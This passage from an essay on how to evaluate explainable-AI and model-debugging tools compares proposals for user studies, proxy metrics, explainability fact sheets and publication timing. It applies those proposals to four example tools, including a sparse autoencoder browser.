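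Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's principle, an author can claim only faithfulness. The checklist makes this harder because the author must also describe a use. If that use is debugging, the intended setting is developers debugging, so the last criterion calls for an expert user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues want such studies to measure whether people do the task better, not whether they find the explanations plausible or satisfying.

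One proposal is to accept an automated score when a test with people isn't possible, provided researchers have already validated the score with people on the same task. Its proponents call this task-grounded objective evaluation. To validate such a score, a researcher might take eight existing debugging tools, compute how stable each tool's explanations are, and have developers use each tool to search for planted faults. If developers find more faults with the more stable tools, the author of a ninth tool could report its stability instead of recruiting developers.

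With only eight tools, the correlation between stability and faults found would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even then, the relationship might not hold for the ninth tool if it produced an entirely new kind of output.

Good proxies may be hard to find. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) cites an experiment on forward simulation, in which people use explanations to predict a model's output. Their accuracy didn't indicate whether the same explanations would help them with a real task. If performance on one human task can predict performance on another so poorly, a computed score needs strong evidence that it is a good proxy.

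Moshkovitz and colleagues say that these scores can't fully replace tests with people, but their checklist allows the scores as a substitute when such tests are impossible. Authors and reviewers will disagree about what counts as impossible. A large company can find twenty machine learning engineers in its own offices, while a doctoral student may not be able to find five.

### Does the exemption for research on model internals cover debugging tools?

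Moshkovitz and colleagues largely exempt studies of a model's internals that aim at scientific understanding. Many developer tools also examine a model's internals, so their creators might hope the exemption covers these tools too.

The proposal by Moshkovitz and colleagues also applies to debugging tools, since it counts model developers among the stakeholders and names debugging as one of the tasks on which researchers should evaluate explanations. Someone who offers a tool for finding faults is claiming that it is useful to developers, even if the tool examines the network's internals.

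The boundary is harder to draw for a paper that describes a mechanism inside a language model and adds that the method will help people debug. One way to decide is to ask what result would make the paper a failure. If the main claim is that the model adds numbers by a particular sequence of steps, the paper fails if the model does something else, even if engineers love the method. A paper that mainly claims engineers can use the method to find faults fails if they find no more than before, however accurate its description of the mechanism. Papers of the first kind still need experiments on the model to show that the mechanism is real.

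### Testing the parts separately

Sokol and Vogt propose choosing what to test based on which part of an explanation system is new. They borrow four kinds of test from software engineering. For a heatmap tool, a unit test would check whether the algorithm calculates correct scores, and an integration test would check whether the scores and the colour scale work together. A system test would cover the whole tool, and an acceptance test would check whether it meets its users' needs.

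Sokol and Vogt use LIME as their example of a system with several parts. LIME is a popular method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. One component divides the input into pieces that people can understand, another generates variations of the input, and a third produces the explanation. If engineers do badly with LIME, a study of the whole system can't show which component caused the problem, or whether the chart presenting the explanation confused them.

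Sokol and Vogt consider an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous because it convinces people of something false. A correct explanation that nobody can use only wastes effort. This difference in harm is a good reason to test correctness before showing explanations to anyone.

Testing parts separately can also save work. If a team finds a way to calculate the same attribution scores in two seconds instead of sixty, it can compare the old and new scores on 1,000 inputs. If they match, engineers don't need to read the same charts again. But a tool can still fail when its parts work well. For example, the investigating agent failed to use the informative output of some AuditBench tools. Sokol and Vogt's scheme includes tests of the whole system, which could catch such failures, but only if evaluators reach that stage.

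### Different uses, different criteria

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which 35 explainability experts rated the importance of 12 criteria for several uses of explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives their average ratings of six criteria for two of the uses. All but two of the experts had experience developing models, and only those with such experience rated the criteria for improving a model.

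| Criterion | Improving a model | Supporting a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Stability (similar cases get similar explanations) | 4.27 | 3.83 |
| Communicating the model's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.26 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.11 |
| Interactivity (answering follow-up questions) | 3.33 | 4.29 |

The experts rated faithfulness and stability as most important for improving a model, which supports Biecek and Samek's view that developers need something different from other users. Liao and colleagues suggest that developers may accept more complex explanations, and one expert wrote that someone improving a model has the skills to work out why it behaves as it does. But the experts rated comprehensibility almost equally important for both uses, so their ratings don't suggest that they would accept developers' tools being harder to understand.

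The survey also included 32 crowdworkers with investing experience, who rated the criteria for every use except improving a model. Liao and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that opinions may not match what helps people in practice. The second problem is serious for developer tools, because the data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues confidently misread their charts.

Liao and colleagues suggest using such ratings as weights. Suppose researchers score two methods out of 10 for faithfulness, stability and interactivity, giving a heatmap program 8, 7 and 2 and a chatbot that explains predictions 6, 5 and 7. Weighted by the experts' ratings, the heatmap program has the higher average for improving a model (6.0 against 5.9), and the chatbot has the higher average for supporting a decision (6.0 against 5.6).

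But a weighted average can produce absurd results. A method that scored 0 for faithfulness and 10 for the other two criteria would get 6.2 for improving a model and beat both. Developers should not want an explanation that has nothing to do with the network, however stable and interactive it is. Faithfulness therefore works better as a minimum that every method must reach before being compared on the other criteria, and the weights are more useful for deciding what to test than for choosing a method.

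### Disclosure and reusable designs

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes a standard description for every explainability method. The template has 36 entries in five groups: what the method can be applied to, how people interact with it, how usable its explanations are, what security and privacy risks it creates, and how it has been validated. One entry covers the intended audience, including whether they need to know about AI or the field of application, and another covers the intended function, such as debugging. The validation entries cover both user studies and synthetic experiments.

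A fact sheet would shorten some arguments between authors and reviewers. If the audience is "machine learning engineers", a reviewer has no reason to ask for a study of the general public, and if the function is "debugging", the author can't easily object to a question about debugging. Sokol and Flach leave authors to fill in the sheets themselves and chose not to propose them as a compulsory standard, because they worry that enforcement could slow research down. A fact sheet can also be complete when the tool is untested, since the author can write "no user study".

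In spring 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work on experiment designs that others could reuse. The seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus*, edited by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, recommends checking that explanations are technically sound before testing them on people. To test whether explanations help people improve a model, the experimenter has to compare the improvement with what people achieve without explanations, not just measure the model before and after. End users' satisfaction matters less for this purpose. For auditing, the participants gave priority to other measures, including whether the auditor actually understands the system and how many cases the explanations cover.

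One of their designs uses a model that sorts tumour images into five types and tends to confuse two of them. Medical experts look at 20 images and correct the model's mistakes, some with explanations and some without. The researchers then retrain the model on the corrected labels and measure whether it improves. The participants recommend including only three mistakes among the 20 images, because more could make the experts lose trust in the model.

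When only three predictions are mistaken, an expert who accepts every prediction is right 85% of the time, and finding one more mistake raises an expert's detection rate by 33 percentage points. Correcting three labels is also unlikely to change a retrained network much. A study of a debugging tool could include many more mistakes, since developers looking for faults expect to find some. It could keep the comparison with and without explanations, which is the part most worth reusing.

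### Four tools

None of these groups has assessed the four tools below, so the table lists the evidence their proposals seem to require. The artefact-removal algorithm makes a network ignore a misleading cue, such as a timestamp. The dashboard shows how much each input contributed to a prediction. The browser lets researchers look through a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entries and the texts that activate them.

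| Proposal | Artefact-removal algorithm | Dashboard for data scientists | Browser for researchers | Same dashboard for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Accuracy of the corrected network | Data scientists doing their task | Depends on the claim | Doctors doing their task |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Developers, if read literally | Data scientists in their usual setting | Largely exempt if the aim is scientific | Doctors in their usual setting |
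| Sokol and Vogt | Computation | Computation for a new algorithm, data scientists for a new display | Researchers, because the output is new | Doctors, because the context is new |
| Stumpf and colleagues | Model improvement with and without the tool | Model improvement with and without the tool | No specific design | Decisions with and without the tool |

The disagreement about artefact removal is mostly about wording. If the software corrects the network from a set of labelled timestamps, nobody has to interpret anything, and the checklist's requirement for human participants makes little sense. The requirement makes more sense if the authors claim that their software supports the whole process of finding and removing a cue, because a developer may first have to notice the timestamps in a group of heatmaps.

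Sokol and Vogt would exempt well-established types of explanation from new user studies, but it is unclear what they mean by "well-established" in a case like the data scientists' dashboard. Bar charts of SHAP scores are among the most familiar explanations, yet Kaur and colleagues found that most people with machine learning experience couldn't accurately describe what the scores meant. Sokol and Vogt cite that study themselves as evidence that experts misinterpret explanations. "Well-established" therefore has to mean that the intended users have understood this type of explanation in tests. If it only meant popular, the exemption would cover some of the charts that most need testing.

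The proposals conflict most clearly over the browser. Moshkovitz and colleagues would largely exempt a paper with a scientific aim from user studies, while Sokol and Vogt would want a new type of explanation tested with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim's principle helps to separate two claims that such a paper might make. If the authors report that suppressing a particular entry makes a language model less flattering, another laboratory can check this by suppressing the entry, without testing whether the browser is easy to use. But if they release the browser because they think other researchers will make discoveries with it, they are making a claim about those researchers.

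A small study could test part of that claim. Researchers who hadn't worked on the browser could look at 20 entries, then predict which of several new texts would activate each one. This form of forward simulation would show whether people understand the entries, but not whether the browser helps them discover anything. It could take an afternoon, which weakens the argument that expert studies are always too expensive.

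Doctors are the least disputed case. Data scientists may have used the dashboard successfully to find faults, but doctors have to decide about a patient and usually can't retrain the model. Liao and colleagues' ratings suggest that doctors would need more interactivity. Sokol and Flach want fact sheets to state the context in which a method was validated, because using it elsewhere could cause unintentional harm. Only the tests of the algorithm still apply to doctors, provided that the underlying model and data remain similar.

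### Before publication, before the claim or before use

All these proposals leave some room to decide when the evidence is due. A reviewer could require a user study before the first publication, before anyone claims that the tool is useful, or before people start to rely on it.

Some sources support starting with tests that take less time than user studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow functional evaluation for methods that aren't yet mature, and *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes it as most appropriate for early feasibility studies. Suppose researchers invent 40 debugging tools, and testing each one takes eight developers two days. Testing all 40 would take 640 developer-days. If computational checks eliminate 30 of them, testing the other ten would take 160.

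The inventors could make this saving without publishing between the stages, by running the cheap tests first and the study afterwards, before submitting a paper. But publishing earlier lets other people do the study. They have less reason to want the tool to succeed, and they can compare several tools using the same developers. They may also have access to developers when the inventors don't. If the study had to be finished first, a good idea could go unpublished for years because its inventors couldn't recruit twenty engineers.

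One objection is that nobody may ever do the later study. Once a method is published, its inventors have less reason to spend months on an experiment that might show it to be useless, and other teams may prefer to develop their own methods. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* describes tests with experts in the intended setting as rare. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Nava Tintarev of Maastricht University said there were few replication studies in explainable AI. Such studies can also be hard to run. An account of the fraud-detection experiment on AIhub, a website about AI research, mentions many logistical problems, because the analysts had to take time away from their regular work.

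Meanwhile, people may start using the tool. Almost half of the practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey had chosen a method partly because it was popular, so an untested method can spread because others already use it. LIME appeared in 2016, and Sokol and Flach wrote in 2020 that recent studies had found its explanations unstable. Later studies do happen, at least for famous methods, but they can come after many people have adopted the method. A debugging tool that only a few laboratories use is much less likely to attract an independent study.

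Conferences could encourage later studies by publishing them more readily. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a substantial contribution rather than as supporting material for a new method. More researchers would have a reason to compare five existing tools carefully if that counted for as much as building a sixth.

One compromise is to require a user study only when someone claims that a method is useful. The inventors can publish the method with evidence that it is faithful, and anyone who later writes that it helps developers has to provide evidence for that. Hullman and her co-authors would also want the inventors to specify at the start a task that the method should improve and a model of how people will use it, but neither requires recruiting anyone. The compromise works less well outside journals, because reviewers have no control over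 a blog post or a talk in which the inventors recommend the tool. A fact sheet that can be updated would help, because it could be marked "not yet tested with developers" from publication until somebody ran the study, and anyone considering the tool could see that.

How much harm an untested tool can do before then depends on how people use its output. A useless tool wastes engineers' time if they use it for an extra search after their usual checks, but it puts patients at risk if they use it instead of those checks and release a diagnostic model because its heatmaps look normal. A company that plans to replace its checks with the tool is also well placed to test it, because it has the engineers, the models and a record of past faults. It can have some of the engineers work without the tool before anyone drops the old checks.
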